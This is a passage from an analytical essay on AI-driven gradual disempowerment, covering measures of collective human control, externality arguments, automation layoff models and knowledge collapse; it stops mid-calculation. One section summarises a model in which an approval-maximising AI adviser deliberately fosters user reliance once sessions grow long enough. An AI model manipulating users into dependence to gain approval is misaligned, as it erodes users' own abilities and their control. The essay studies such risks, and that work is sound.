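Because control combines these different kinds of good, a remedy that helps one part may damage another. Suppose a government gave every citizen an equally capable AI negotiator. This would even out influence over each decision. But if the negotiators settled matters among themselves faster than anyone could follow, citizens would collectively be much less able to correct the results.

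### Attempts to measure control

Chin and colleagues offer a framework for diagnosing losses of control, but no numerical scale. To apply it, a researcher would have to name the group and its goals, then collect evidence on whether the group achieved them through its own actions. This is feasible for a company, but humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals. One practical substitute would be to list known failures in public systems and record how long each took from discovery to repair. It would be a warning sign if these delays grew over time.

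The systems that people are supposed to control can also change people's goals. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which turning on the algorithmic feed shifted users' political attitudes, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. If people came to want whatever their systems supplied, they would achieve all their goals and appear to be fully in control.

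Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, avoids this problem by holding the person's original goals fixed. His disempowerment index compares two values, both judged by those goals:

loss = what the person could attain alone at the start − what the person can expect to attain now

In his simplest example, somebody repeatedly chooses between a hard task that they value at 1 and an easy task that they value at 0. Alone, they would always choose the hard one. An adviser recommends the easy one, and the person follows the advice 30 per cent of the time. The person can now get only 0.7 per round on average, a loss of 0.3.

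In this model, reliance grows as the adviser encourages it. Oberman assumes that the adviser's reward is the user's approval, and that users approve more of an adviser they already rely on. Encouraging reliance loses the adviser some approval immediately but gains it more later. With Oberman's numbers, an adviser that maximises approval never encourages reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but does so in sessions of 16. The exact threshold applies only to this example, but the model shows why a researcher would have to measure reliance repeatedly, since a test at launch could miss most of it.

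The index needs data on what the person could do unaided, what they originally wanted and how much of their behaviour follows advice. A researcher could collect these for one person and one task by testing the person before and after a period of AI use. For a whole society, the unaided baseline is much harder to find, because once nearly everyone uses AI there is no comparable society without it. Oberman also leaves out the decline of unaided skill, and he says his results apply to single relationships, not whole systems. Adding up individual scores would not solve this, because townspeople who have never consulted an AI would score zero even if the retailer and every other employer no longer needed them.

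The index also counts helpful advice in people's favor, so a well-treated population living on transfers might show no loss. One component comes closer to measuring control. It is what people could attain alone minus what they could still secure if the adviser turned against them. Like the working definition, it counts dependence on someone's goodwill as a loss even while the goodwill lasts.

Sienicki and Sienicki represent human agency as a number between 0 (no meaningful influence) and 1 (strong influence). They call it conceptual shorthand and leave open how people share the influence and which decisions they can contest. An actual score would require a list of important decisions, evidence on whether people could challenge or revise each one, and weights for combining the results. The score would depend heavily on the weights. If people can correct nine of a country's ten main institutions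 but not its electoral system, a simple average gives 0.9, although without working elections they might soon lose the ability to correct the other nine. The paper also distinguishes low agency at one moment from permanent loss, and showing permanent loss requires separate evidence that people could not recover their agency.

### Rough indicators

Without a full measure of collective human control, researchers could track simpler figures, such as labour's share of income, the part of national income that goes to workers. Statistical offices already publish this figure, and it is relevant because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues, people who lose economic leverage also lose political influence. But the share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as rising rents or weaker competition between firms. It can also lag behind a loss of control, because workers' bargaining power may weaken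 as soon as an employer could replace them, before anyone loses a job. And an economy's need for labour does not guarantee workers any influence, since slave economies depended heavily on the labour of people who had almost no control.

The share of decisions that people delegate is a more direct indicator, and a firm could calculate it from its own records, but deciding what to count is difficult. An agent may place 10,000 small orders while a person makes the one decision about which suppliers it may use. The agent then makes almost all the decisions, but the person may still control the firm's purchasing. The share also rises when agents do work that nobody was doing before, such as the small negotiations that Keil's clients used to skip. It falls if people approve every recommendation without reading it, because the records then show a human decision.

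How people delegate to AI also affects the skills they gain. A 2025 study of management consultants by Randazzo and colleagues, summarised by Chin and colleagues, found that those who questioned and extended the AI's work at every stage gained skills, as did those who used it only for selected tasks. Those who handed over the analysis and the judgement worked quickly but did not build skill in their own field or in using AI.

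The most informative indicator is probably whether people can reverse a delegation without unacceptable delays, errors or expense, because this tests the ability itself. A firm or ministry could run a drill in which staff work without the AI system for a week, and record all three. Chin and colleagues describe randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) that amount to a small version of this test. Some participants practised fraction problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. These participants then solved 57 per cent of the test problems, compared with 73 per cent among people who had never had the assistant.

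Drills in single organisations would still miss part of the problem. Ten hospitals might each show that they could replace their AI system with temporary staff, while all ten were counting on the same small agency. A drill also has to specify who could order the reversal. The retailer's owner may be able to rehire eight buyers within a month, but the townspeople cannot make the owner do so.

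## Whether the loss counts as an externality

The retailer owes the townspeople nothing for the influence they have lost. The argument for treating this loss as an externality has four steps:

1. When an adopter (a person, firm or public body) delegates work to an AI system, other people lose influence.
2. Those people did not agree to lose it.
3. The adopter does not pay for the loss.
4. Adopters therefore delegate too much.

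The first step has the weakest evidence. Nobody has measured how much influence other people lose when one firm delegates, so the case rests mostly on the reasoning in *Gradual Disempowerment* about institutions that need people's labour. Some delegation increases people's influence, as when a tenants' association uses AI to read planning documents in time to object. The loss is also small as long as most other employers still need people.

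The second step is easy to accept but proves little. *The Problem of Externalities*, a chapter of a public finance textbook, warns that "third-party effects" is too loose a definition for policy, because almost any important activity in a connected economy affects outsiders. According to Econlib, some people even argue that wealth creates an externality by provoking envy.

The third step is mostly right. Suppose each of the town's 40,000 residents would pay 50 cents a year to keep the influence they lose through the retailer's purchase. Their combined loss is worth $20,000 a year, of which the owner, as one resident, bears 50 cents. The step is less obvious when the adopter is a government, since the citizens who lose influence also elect it. But each voter bears only a tiny part of the harm from a careless vote, and Econlib gives voter ignorance as an example of an externality within politics.

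Even if all three steps are true, the fourth does not follow. The loss might be only a change in prices, or smaller than what people gain from the products. Preventing it might do more harm than allowing it, and delegation might bring outsiders benefits that nobody pays for.

### Lost wages and lost influence

Economists distinguish pecuniary externalities, which affect others only through market prices, from real ones. Real externalities, which the IMF (2010) calls "technical externalities", change what other people can consume or produce, and the product's price does not reflect this effect. Tibor Scitovsky's *Two Concepts of External Economies* (1954) gives an influential account of the distinction. If people lose influence only because their wages fall, the loss seems to be pecuniary.

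An example in *Which is a sign of the market working* shows why this matters. Supermarkets install self-checkout machines, need fewer cashiers and pay lower wages. Suppose that the wage falls by one dollar an hour and that cashiers still work a million hours a year. The cashiers lose a million dollars, but their employers gain the same amount:

net effect of the wage change = (hours bought − hours sold) × 1 dollar = 0.

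Some cashiers will also leave for other work. If the wage changes only slightly, those who leave were almost indifferent between the two jobs, so their move makes little difference to total welfare. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) sets out both parts of this reasoning before showing where it fails. In complete and competitive markets, a price effect moves money from one group to another without making the economy less efficient. The cashiers may still have a good claim to compensation, but their lower wage does not show that there are too many machines.

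Markets are complete when people can trade everything that matters to them, including insurance against every risk. No actual economy meets this condition. A trainee buyer, for instance, cannot insure against the disappearance of the profession. Greenwald and Stiglitz offer a general test for such economies. They imagine that a government introduces a small tax *t* and compensates every household for its effects. The money left over, *R*, then changes as follows:

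d*R*/d*t* = Σ (∂π/∂*z*)(d*z*/d*t*) − Σ (∂*E*/∂*z*)(d*z*/d*t*)

The first sum covers all firms and the second all households. π is a firm's profit, and *E* is what a household must spend to stay as well off as before. *z* stands for anything that affects firms or households apart from prices and their own choices, such as pollution. If the result is not zero, some small tax or subsidy could make everyone better off.

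In one of their examples, employers cannot tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them, so *z* is the average quality of the people looking for work. Each good worker who joins the pool raises the average for all employers but receives no reward for it. Any small tax that improves the average is therefore beneficial, even though the example involves no pollution.

This result weakens the objection but does not show that AI is a problem. Greenwald and Stiglitz find that some tax or subsidy would almost always help where information is imperfect and markets are incomplete, so the result applies to most of the economy. It does not show whether a government should discourage or encourage delegation. They also leave out the politics of introducing such taxes, and acknowledge that critics may therefore doubt that the improvement is possible.

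### Automation and learning at work

A model closer to the retailer's case comes from Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*. People in the model start as workers, learn by doing tasks, and later become managers who use their skill to create new tasks. Their skill as workers grows at the rate

ϕ = δ(*f* − τ\*),

where *f* is the total range of tasks, τ\* is the part that firms have automated, and δ is the speed of learning. The paper's simulations set δ at 0.02. If there are four units of tasks and firms have automated two, skill grows at 4 per cent. When firms automate a third unit, the rate falls to 2 per cent.

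A firm that automates a task saves a wage but ignores the resulting slowdown in workers' learning, because the people it would have trained can take their skill elsewhere. No worker can prevent this by accepting lower pay, since one person's wage is too small to change what a firm automates. Afrouzi and colleagues call the externality pecuniary because it operates through wages and careers, but they find that it makes the economy inefficient. A planner who took learning into account would compare the cost of the technology with *w*(1 − κ) instead of the full wage *w*, where κ reflects the value of what people learn. If a task costs 50 dollars in wages and κ is 0.2, a firm will automate it if software costs less than 50 dollars, but the planner would do so only if the software cost less than 40.

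If learning matters enough, the model has two long-run outcomes at the same technology price. In one, workers keep many tasks and become skilled managers, who use the technology to create more tasks, and cheaper technology makes people better off. In the other, firms automate so much entry-level work that few people learn anything, and cheaper technology makes the problem worse. Firms earn almost the same profits in both, so nobody could tell from their accounts which one the economy was in. Wages could be misleading, because in the bad outcome people leave junior jobs quickly, which makes workers' skill scarce, and employers pay more for a given amount of it.

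Afrouzi and colleagues chose the parameter values in their simulations, so the results illustrate the mechanism and do not predict which outcome is likelier. Other assumptions can remove the externality. In a model by Garicano and Rayo (2025), which Afrouzi and colleagues discuss, an expert and a novice bargain over training, and the novice can pay for it by accepting a lower wage. The disagreement is partly about how people learn. If one employer deliberately teaches a worker, the two can agree on a price, but this is much harder if workers learn from the whole range of work an industry offers.

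The people in Afrouzi and colleagues' model lose skill and lifetime income, not political influence. The connection to collective control is indirect but plausible, because without junior purchasing staff there will eventually be no senior staff who could take purchasing back from software.

### Influence that nobody buys or sells

Political and cultural influence mostly has no price. The retailer never paid the townspeople for the right to ignore them, and no market price reflects their loss of influence, so the loss looks like a real externality.

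An effect can begin in a market and still be more than a price effect. Greenwald and Stiglitz allow *z* to depend on what people buy and sell, as the average quality of workers does in their example. A critic could object that the influence came from the labour market and disappeared because software became cheaper than wages, but the important question is whether somebody else's gain cancels the loss.

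Sometimes the influence that one group loses passes to someone else. If the eight buyers used to share decisions about suppliers with the owner, and the owner now makes them alone, the owner has gained roughly the influence that the buyers lost. This resembles the cashiers' dollar, and the objection to it is mainly about fairness. But if the buyers also understood the firm's purchasing well enough to stop a dangerous supplier, and nobody can do so after they leave, that ability is lost without anyone gaining it. The argument from externalities is therefore strongest for the ability to correct institutions and weakest for influence that people compete over.

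### When the products are worth more than the control

People may knowingly prefer cheap, convenient products to keeping some of their influence. *Externality* (Buchanan and Stubblebine, 1962) gives a test for whether such a loss is worth correcting. It calls an externality Pareto-relevant if the people affected could compensate the person causing it for changing course, and everyone involved would still be better off. An externality that fails this test is real, but correcting it would waste resources.

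The blog Knowledge Problem explains the distinction with a gardener whose flowers delight the neighbours. One neighbour offers the gardener 20 dollars in thanks. If the gardener plants more flowers as a result, the externality was Pareto-relevant. If the gardener has already planted so many that another 20 dollars makes no difference to the number planted, the externality was Pareto-irrelevant.

Suppose full delegation saves the retailer 300,000 dollars a year, and other people value the influence they lose at 100,000. They could not offer enough to stop the purchase, and stopping it would cost 200,000 dollars more than it saved. But the retailer might be able to keep one experienced buyer with the power to overrule the agent. If this costs 40,000 dollars and preserves influence worth 70,000, there is a possible gain of 30,000. So a firm can be right to delegate most of its purchasing but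 wrong to delegate all of it, which a comparison of only full delegation with none would miss.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated what AI tools are worth to their American users, but no comparable estimate exists for collective control. Asking people what they would pay to keep that control would also bias the estimate, because their answers depend on what they can afford. A buyer who has lost her salary can offer less for her influence, even if she cares about it just as much. Further delegation would therefore pass the test more easily when people had already lost more.

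### Restrictions also harm people

A rule that stopped the retailer from replacing its buyers would protect the townspeople's influence, but it would raise the retailer's costs and probably its customers' bills. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that all such problems are reciprocal. His example was a confectioner whose machinery disturbed a doctor next door. Protecting the doctor would harm the confectioner, so Coase thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious of the two harms.

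The person who causes a problem may not be the one who can solve it most cheaply. In another of Coase's examples, a factory's smoke does 100 dollars of damage a year, and a device that prevents it costs 90. Taxing the factory 100 dollars would lead it to install the device. But if the residents could avoid the damage by moving or taking precautions for 40 dollars, society would save 50 dollars by letting the smoke continue. The townspeople may also have cheaper ways to keep their influence than making the retailer employ buyers. A public inspector with access to the agent's records might protect them better than eight employees who seldom spoke up.

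Coase's residents can still move after the smoke arrives, but people who lose collective control may also lose the means of protecting themselves, since they can appoint an inspector only if their government responds to them. The remedy that looks cheapest today might therefore be unavailable in twenty years, which is a reason to compare remedies on reliability as well as cost.

Coase also objected to comparing an imperfect market with an ideal world. A government that decides which firms may use AI would gain power over those firms, and established companies might persuade it to keep out new competitors. Restricting delegation could therefore reduce collective control in one place while preserving it in another. Coase compared arrangements by the market value of what they produced, but he thought actual choices between them should consider their effects on all areas of life, so lost influence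 can be part of the comparison. He rejected only the presumption that the adopter should always be the one to change.

### External benefits of AI

AI also benefits people who do not pay for it. A hospital that uses AI to detect an outbreak early protects people who have never been its patients. Firms can also copy a rival's successful way of using an agent. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators capture only a small part of the gains from innovation and that consumers receive most of them. If AI follows this pattern, its external benefits could outweigh the loss of control.

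However, Nordhaus's estimate concerns the people who create a technology, while the argument about delegation concerns those who use it. Many of the gains that AI developers fail to capture go to their customers. The retailer's savings may be a good reason to support research, but they are no reason for it to delegate more than it wants to, because it already counts them when it decides whether to buy an agent.

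Some other apparent benefits are price effects. If competition forces the retailer to cut its prices, shoppers gain what the retailer gives up. Anyone who sets aside a cashier's lower wage as merely pecuniary has to treat the shopper's lower bill the same way. Margolis and a co-author similarly argue that some "network externalities", the benefits that users of a technology are supposed to bring one another, are pecuniary and that markets already account for others.

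After removing such items, an economist would compare what remains for one more unit of delegation:

net external cost = external cost − external benefit.

If delegating a task costs other people 15 dollars' worth of influence and brings them 20 dollars' worth of benefits they don't pay for, there is too little delegation of that task. The net effect on others could easily have opposite signs for purchasing and for detecting outbreaks, so a single verdict on AI would be wrong about one of them. Afrouzi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the two uses of technology in their model. Their planner taxes the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidises spending on new ones at the same rate. They warn that a uniform tax on the technology could backfire, because it would also discourage creating work that people learn from.

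### When the label applies

The loss of collective control is an externality worth correcting if a particular kind of delegation meets all of these conditions:

- Other people lose an ability that nobody else gains to the same extent.
- The adopter bears little of the loss and has no agreement with those who bear the rest.
- Some change by the adopter would save other people more than it cost, and they have no cheaper and equally reliable way to protect themselves.
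- The loss is larger than the unpaid benefits that the same delegation brings to outsiders.

The closest case is probably an industry in which most employers stop training people for work that the public may one day need people to take back from AI. One shop that replaces a few employees who easily find similar jobs does not meet the first condition. A cooperative whose members are the only people affected does not meet the second, if they understood what they were giving up when they voted for the purchase.

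The loss can also fail to count as an externality where the harm is greatest. If a few hundred owners acquire all the influence that everyone else loses, control has been transferred but not necessarily reduced, so the result may not be inefficient. Most people would still object to living in such a society, but they would need an argument about justice to explain why.

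## How sensible separate choices add up to too much delegation

People might expect firms to hold back from delegation that costs the public more than it earns. A small model with invented numbers shows why they might not. One million firms can each gain $10,000 a year by delegating some work to AI. Each delegation also takes a little collective control away from 100 million people, and each of them values that loss at a tenth of a cent a year. One firm's decision therefore costs the public

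100,000,000 × $0.001 = $100,000 a year.

The firm's owner is one of the 100 million, so she weighs a gain of $10,000 against a loss of $0.001 and delegates. Every other owner does the same:

total gain = 1,000,000 × $10,000 = $10 billion a year

total loss = 1,000,000 × $100,000 = $100 billion a year

Together they are $90 billion a year worse off. Each person has lost control worth $1,000 a year through a million decisions, each causing a loss too small for them to notice.

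Each owner still comes out ahead, because she gains $10,000 from her own firm and loses $1,000 along with everyone else. She would sensibly vote against a ban on delegation even if she understood the arithmetic. The other 99 million people lose $1,000 each without the gain. If everyone instead owned an equal share of every firm, one firm's delegation would bring each shareholder a hundredth of a cent and cost them a tenth of a cent, so shareholders would want managers to stop delegating. Actual ownership lies between these extremes.

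The conclusion also depends heavily on the value of control. If each person values the loss from one delegation at $0.00005 instead of $0.001, a delegation costs the public only $5,000. Full delegation then gains $10 billion and costs $5 billion, and a ban would be a mistake. The gain and the cost are equal at $0.0001, or a hundredth of a cent. Firms in the model behave the same at all of these values. They would not stop even if there were too much delegation, so widespread delegation is no evidence that there is too much.

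Nobody could say in a survey whether a loss is worth a tenth of a cent or a two-hundredth of a cent. People might find it easier to value the total, which is $1,000 a year in the first case and $50 in the second. But dividing that total by the number of firms gives the harm from one more delegation only if every delegation does equal harm.

### Harm that arrives all at once

Collective control may not fall by the same amount each time a firm delegates. A country needs a certain number of people who could take important work back from AI, and losing some of them makes little difference while enough remain. Suppose nobody loses anything until 600,000 firms have delegated. At that point each person loses control worth $1,000 a year, and further delegation does not increase the loss.

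Almost every firm could now truthfully say that its own decision harmed nobody. The first 599,999 delegations cost nothing, the next one costs $100 billion a year, and the remaining 400,000 cost nothing more. The best outcome would be for 599,999 firms to delegate, gaining almost $6 billion without causing any loss. Instead, all one million delegate, and the public is as badly off as before.

The claim that a single delegation is harmless looks weaker once people admit that they do not know where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to lie at any number from one to a million, each delegation has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing it:

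expected loss = $100 billion ÷ 1,000,000 = $100,000.

This is the same figure as in the original example, even though each firm has 999,999 chances in a million of doing no harm.

A long period without harm may give false reassurance. When half a million firms have delegated, the recorded gains would be $5 billion a year, with no losses. But if the threshold must lie somewhere in the second half million, each further delegation now has a one-in-500,000 chance of crossing it, and its expected loss has doubled to $200,000. If people had thought there might be no threshold at all, though, the same record would rightly make them more confident.

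Better information alone would not stop the firms from delegating. An owner who knew that hers would be the 600,000th firm to delegate would still do it, because her $10,000 gain exceeds her own $1,000 share of the damage. Recovery is even harder, because once all the firms have delegated, 400,001 of them must return the work to people before anyone regains control. Each would give up $10,000 a year, and nobody would see an improvement until the 400,001st had done so.

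### When talking helps

In both versions of the example, delegating is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a firm's best choice whatever the other firms do. Meetings and promises do not change this, because even if every owner promised to hold back, each would gain $10,000 by breaking the promise.

The best-known case of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma. Police question two suspects separately, and each can get a shorter sentence by confessing, whether or not the other confesses. Both therefore confess, and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet. This is similar to the position of the parents who bought AI subscriptions for their children even though they would have preferred a world without such subscriptions.

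A coordination failure is different because each firm's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose a retailer earns $5,000 more with human buyers than with an AI agent when most other firms also use human buyers, since colleges then train new buyers and suppliers employ salespeople who can deal with them. Once most firms have switched to agents, the retailer earns $10,000 less with human buyers. Both situations are stable. If the firms are stuck with agents, a convincing joint promise to rehire human buyers might be enough to bring them back, because each firm would want to keep the promise if it expected the others to.

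One can tell which structure an industry has by asking whether a firm would go back to human staff if it knew all its rivals were doing so. If it would, a trade association might solve the problem. Otherwise, something has to change what each firm gains from delegating.

### Firms that automate away their customers

Layoffs can make automation a dominant strategy because the workers whom firms replace are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of identical firms, each of which chooses what share of its jobs to automate. Their result depends on four quantities:

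- *s* is the saving from automating one job, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- ℓ is the spending that the industry loses for each automated job. It equals λ(1 − η)*w*, where *w* is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost wages that they recover through new jobs or benefits.
- *N* is the number of firms.
- *k* is friction. It measures how quickly the cost of fitting AI into a firm rises as the firm automates more.

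A firm that automates one more job keeps the whole saving, *s*. It bears only ℓ/*N* of the lost spending, because all *N* firms share the fall in sales. If it has already automated a share α of its jobs, friction adds a cost of *k*α. The firm stops when *s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α reaches zero, which gives

each firm's automation rate = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*.

If the firms chose a common rate to maximise their total profit, they would count all of the lost spending:

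joint optimum = (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

Other firms' choices do not appear in the formula for a single firm's rate, and this is what makes the rate a dominant strategy.

For a worked example, set the wage at 1 and suppose that AI does a job for half of that, so *s* = 0.5. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 40 per cent of lost wages, so ℓ = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. With ten firms and *k* = 1:

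each firm's automation rate = 0.5 − 0.03 = 0.47

joint optimum = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.20

The firms automate 47 per cent of their jobs, although they would all earn more if they all stopped at 20 per cent. When every firm chooses the same rate α, profit per job changes by (*s* − ℓ)α − *k*α²/2 compared with no automation. It rises by 0.02 at the joint optimum of 20 per cent but falls by about 0.016 at 47 per cent, so the firms end up worse off than they were without the technology. Workers' income, including what they recover, falls to 72 per cent of its original level, compared with 88 per cent if the firms had stopped at 20 per cent.

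No firm can improve matters alone. A firm that cut its rate from 0.47 to 0.20 while the other nine kept theirs unchanged would lose about 0.036 per job, but each firm would gain that amount if all ten made the same cut together.

Competition makes the problem worse, because a firm with more rivals bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. The table uses the same numbers as the example and varies only the number of firms. The last column gives the tax per automated job that would bring firms to the joint optimum. It equals ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), the part of the lost spending that falls on rivals.

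| Firms in the industry | Each firm's automation rate | Joint optimum | Correcting tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.497 | 0.20 | 0.297 |

Without friction, firms automate all their jobs or none, and the model can become an exact prisoner's dilemma. For example, suppose there are two firms, and automating a job saves the firm that does it 0.4 but reduces spending by 0.6, a loss the two firms share equally. The next table shows how one firm's profit per job changes.

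| | The other firm keeps its staff | The other firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its staff | 0 | −0.3 |
| This firm automates | +0.1 | −0.2 |

Automating is better in both columns, so both firms automate and each loses 0.2.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that excessive automation harms both owners and workers. In their model, each firm would welcome a limit that bound all of them, whereas the owners in the example of the million firms gained from delegation and would have resisted a ban.

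However, their conclusion depends on what they count. In the basic model, firms produce the same quantity whether people or machines do the work, and when customers spend less, the price falls until everything sells. Buyers then get the same goods for less money, a gain that the comparison of profits and wages leaves out. The missing spending may also reappear in another industry if owners use their profits there. In a later version of the paper, they acknowledge the issue and discuss when the lost demand is a real loss and when it is only pecuniary (a transfer through prices). The case for a real loss is probably strongest in something like a recession, when weak spending leaves people and equipment idle.

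### Why most remedies fail in the model

A policy corrects the problem only if it changes what a firm gains by automating one more job. The table applies the paper's formulas to the ten-firm example.

| Policy | Firms' automation rate | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Universal basic income | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Tax on profits | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 0.46 | 0.20 |
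| Retraining raises recovered wages from 40 to 70 per cent | 0.485 | 0.35 |
| Five of the ten firms agree to act as one | 0.35 for members, 0.47 for the rest | 0.20 |
| Tax of 0.27 per automated job | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have a job. It raises total spending, but a firm that automates one more job still causes the same fall in sales and bears a tenth of it. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of a large profit as of a small one, so it doesn't change which rate of automation is most profitable.

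Profit-sharing helps slightly, because workers spend some of the money on the industry's products. Even if workers received all the profits, the rate would fall only to about 0.45. Firms would not share profits voluntarily, because with these numbers a firm that gives its workers an extra dollar gets back about five cents in sales.

Retraining halves the gap between the two rates, from 0.27 to 0.135, but it does so by making more automation desirable. If displaced workers recovered their full wages, the gap would disappear. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, because most of the extra spending would benefit their rivals. If only half the firms agreed to limit automation, the other half could benefit from their restraint. A later section on bargaining discusses this problem.

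The abstract of the paper's March 2026 version states without qualification that only an automation tax can eliminate the excess. The later version says more about when this holds. Displaced workers must not fully recover their wages, and some of their spending must leave the industry. There must also be many firms, and they must be unable to observe one another's automation or make binding contracts about it. If any of these conditions is not met, another policy may work, or there may be no excess to correct. The tax also has practical problems, such as how to measure an automated job, which are part of designing taxes on delegation.

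Scott, an advocate of basic income, replied to the paper in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, calling the paper's core idea good but disputing its finding about basic income. Part of the disagreement is about what the payment is for. A basic income can keep people out of poverty without changing how much firms automate, and according to the paper's later version, the result does not apply to every design. For instance, a payment that goes only to displaced workers counts in the model as recovered wages and does narrow the gap.

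Basic income becomes more important if AI gets much cheaper to install. If friction in the ten-firm example falls from 1 to 0.2, both formulas give full automation, so the gap disappears and an automation tax has nothing to correct. Yet workers' income falls to 40 per cent of its original level. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against treating the vanished gap as good news, and here they recommend a basic income funded by a tax on profits.

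### How much depends on the assumptions

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several assumptions of their basic model. If AI produces more per job than people do, the gap widens, because each firm automates to take customers from its rivals, and these efforts cancel out. If wages can fall, replacing people saves less, so the problem starts later and is smaller but does not disappear. If owners spend some of their profits in the industry, the gap narrows too.

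The more basic uncertainty is whether AI will displace many people who cannot find equally good work. The paper cites Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and older research in which displaced workers suffered large, lasting earnings losses. But one company's layoffs are weak evidence about an economy, and few firms in the four-country survey of executives reported any effect of AI on employment. The model describes what could happen if displacement became common.

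*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) assumes that firms have to keep paying their human teams when sales fall, which turns the dominant strategy into a coordination failure. Firms in its model choose between automating work and giving AI tools to a human team. For illustration, suppose that a team adds 20 cents to a firm's earnings on each dollar of sales and costs $150,000 a year more than full automation. With annual sales of $1 million, the team adds $200,000 and is worth keeping. If other firms' layoffs reduce sales to $600,000, the team adds only $120,000, and the firm automates to protect itself. That further reduces demand for firms that still employ people.

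The economy can therefore settle with high demand and many human teams, or with low demand and few. Better AI can push it from the good outcome to the bad one even when the good one is still possible. A Pigouvian tax on automation may then fail to bring it back. The tax makes each firm respond to the effect of a small change, but near the bad outcome a small move back to human teams may do no good unless many firms move at once. This weakens the case for relying on the tax alone, since it is hard to tell from outside whether a firm automates because automation is always cheaper or because its customers have lost their jobs.

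### Knowledge that nobody replenishes

People can also lose something they share when AI advice is so good that they stop learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes good decisions as requiring two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is about how the world works and is useful to everyone, while specific knowledge is about one person's situation. An investor, for example, needs to understand what bonds and shares are, and also how much money she can afford to lose.

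People usually acquire general knowledge and knowledge about their own situation through the same effort. An investor who reads about shares to plan her retirement also learns something general and passes a little of it on. The benefit to others is a learning externality, because she does not count it when she decides how much to study. If an AI agent that knows her circumstances tells her what to buy, she studies less. Her decision may well improve, but the community receives a little less general knowledge.

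This decline can reinforce itself, because general knowledge makes further study more worthwhile. A simplified example shows how this can create a tipping point. Suppose a community's general knowledge is a stock of between 0 and 100 points, and a fifth of it becomes outdated each year. If the stock is at least 50, people find it worth studying and add 20 points a year. Below 50, they have too little to build on, so they don't study and add nothing. A community that starts at 60 points has 68 a year later and gradually approaches 100. One that starts at 45 falls to 36, then to 29, and eventually to almost nothing.

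Better AI advice makes study less worthwhile, so people need a larger stock of knowledge before they choose to study. If the required stock rises from 50 to 70 points, the community that was improving from 60 points now declines. If it rises above 100, every community declines, however much it knew at the start. Acemoglu and colleagues find the same pattern in their full model when people's willingness to study responds strongly enough to AI advice. More accurate advice first widens the range of starting stocks that lead to collapse, and beyond a certain accuracy, collapse is the only long-run outcome.

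Excellent AI advice about individual circumstances cannot make up for a loss of general knowledge, because a decision needs both general and specific knowledge. Suppose the quality of a decision is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for each kind of knowledge. With 0.9 for general knowledge and 0.6 for specific knowledge, quality is 0.54. AI that raises the specific score to 0.9 immediately improves quality to 0.81. If general knowledge later drops to 0.3, quality falls to 0.27, half of what it was without AI. The best level of AI accuracy is therefore usually between useless and perfect.

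For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues consider garbling, which means deliberately making an agent's recommendations less precise so that people still have a reason to learn. They work out the best such policy over two periods. The simplified example shows why timing could matter. A community with 45 points that needs 70 will not recover by itself. If a near-moratorium on AI advice lowered the required stock to 40, people would start studying again and would have about 72 points after three years. The community could then allow the better advice again, up to a cap that kept the required stock at 70.

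Garbling would give people worse advice than their AI could provide, perhaps about an illness, and competing vendors have little reason to offer it. Helping people share what they learn looks more attractive, because in the model, better pooling of human knowledge always makes people better off and also makes collapse less likely.

Some evidence suggests that AI discourages shared learning, but it isn't conclusive. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that found less activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as people turned to AI for help. Other research found that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute. But less activity doesn't necessarily mean less knowledge, since many questions on such sites repeat old ones. AI also helps people learn in some settings. Acemoglu and colleagues mention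 customer-service agents who benefited from background information from AI, and scientists who used AI to design new proteins.

Whether the model applies to a field therefore depends mostly on whether AI replaces study there or makes it more rewarding. It also depends on people learning general and specific things together. If they could easily learn one without the other, AI could take over the specific part and leave the general part to people.

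### AI systems that learn from AI output

AI products may also get worse as people contribute less. AI models need information that people have discovered, tested and written down. Models trained mainly on other models' output can lose accuracy and variety, a problem known as model collapse. A travel website that replaces its writers with AI saves on wages but stops sending anyone to check whether a hotel is still open. Later models train on its articles and may repeat the outdated descriptions. The website bears very little of this damage because the models also learn from millions of other sites.

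Developers have reasons to limit the problem, since their customers will notice bad answers. They can filter out machine-written text, keep older human writing and pay people for new work. Acemoglu and colleagues also allow for synthetic data, which AI generates without human effort. As long as such data does not fully replace what people discover, their main results still hold, but general knowledge no longer falls to zero.

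### What happens when control enters the models

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure wages and profits. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar measure how well people's decisions turn out, and the worry about model collapse is about the quality of what AI produces. None of these approaches puts a value on collective control, although a country in which few people understood finance or medicine would find it harder to correct its banks or hospitals.

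Adding such a value changes the recommendations. Suppose that each automated job in the ten-firm example also costs the public control worth 0.1, and that the firms bear none of this. The best rate for everyone is then

(*s* − ℓ − 0.1)/*k* = 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.10,

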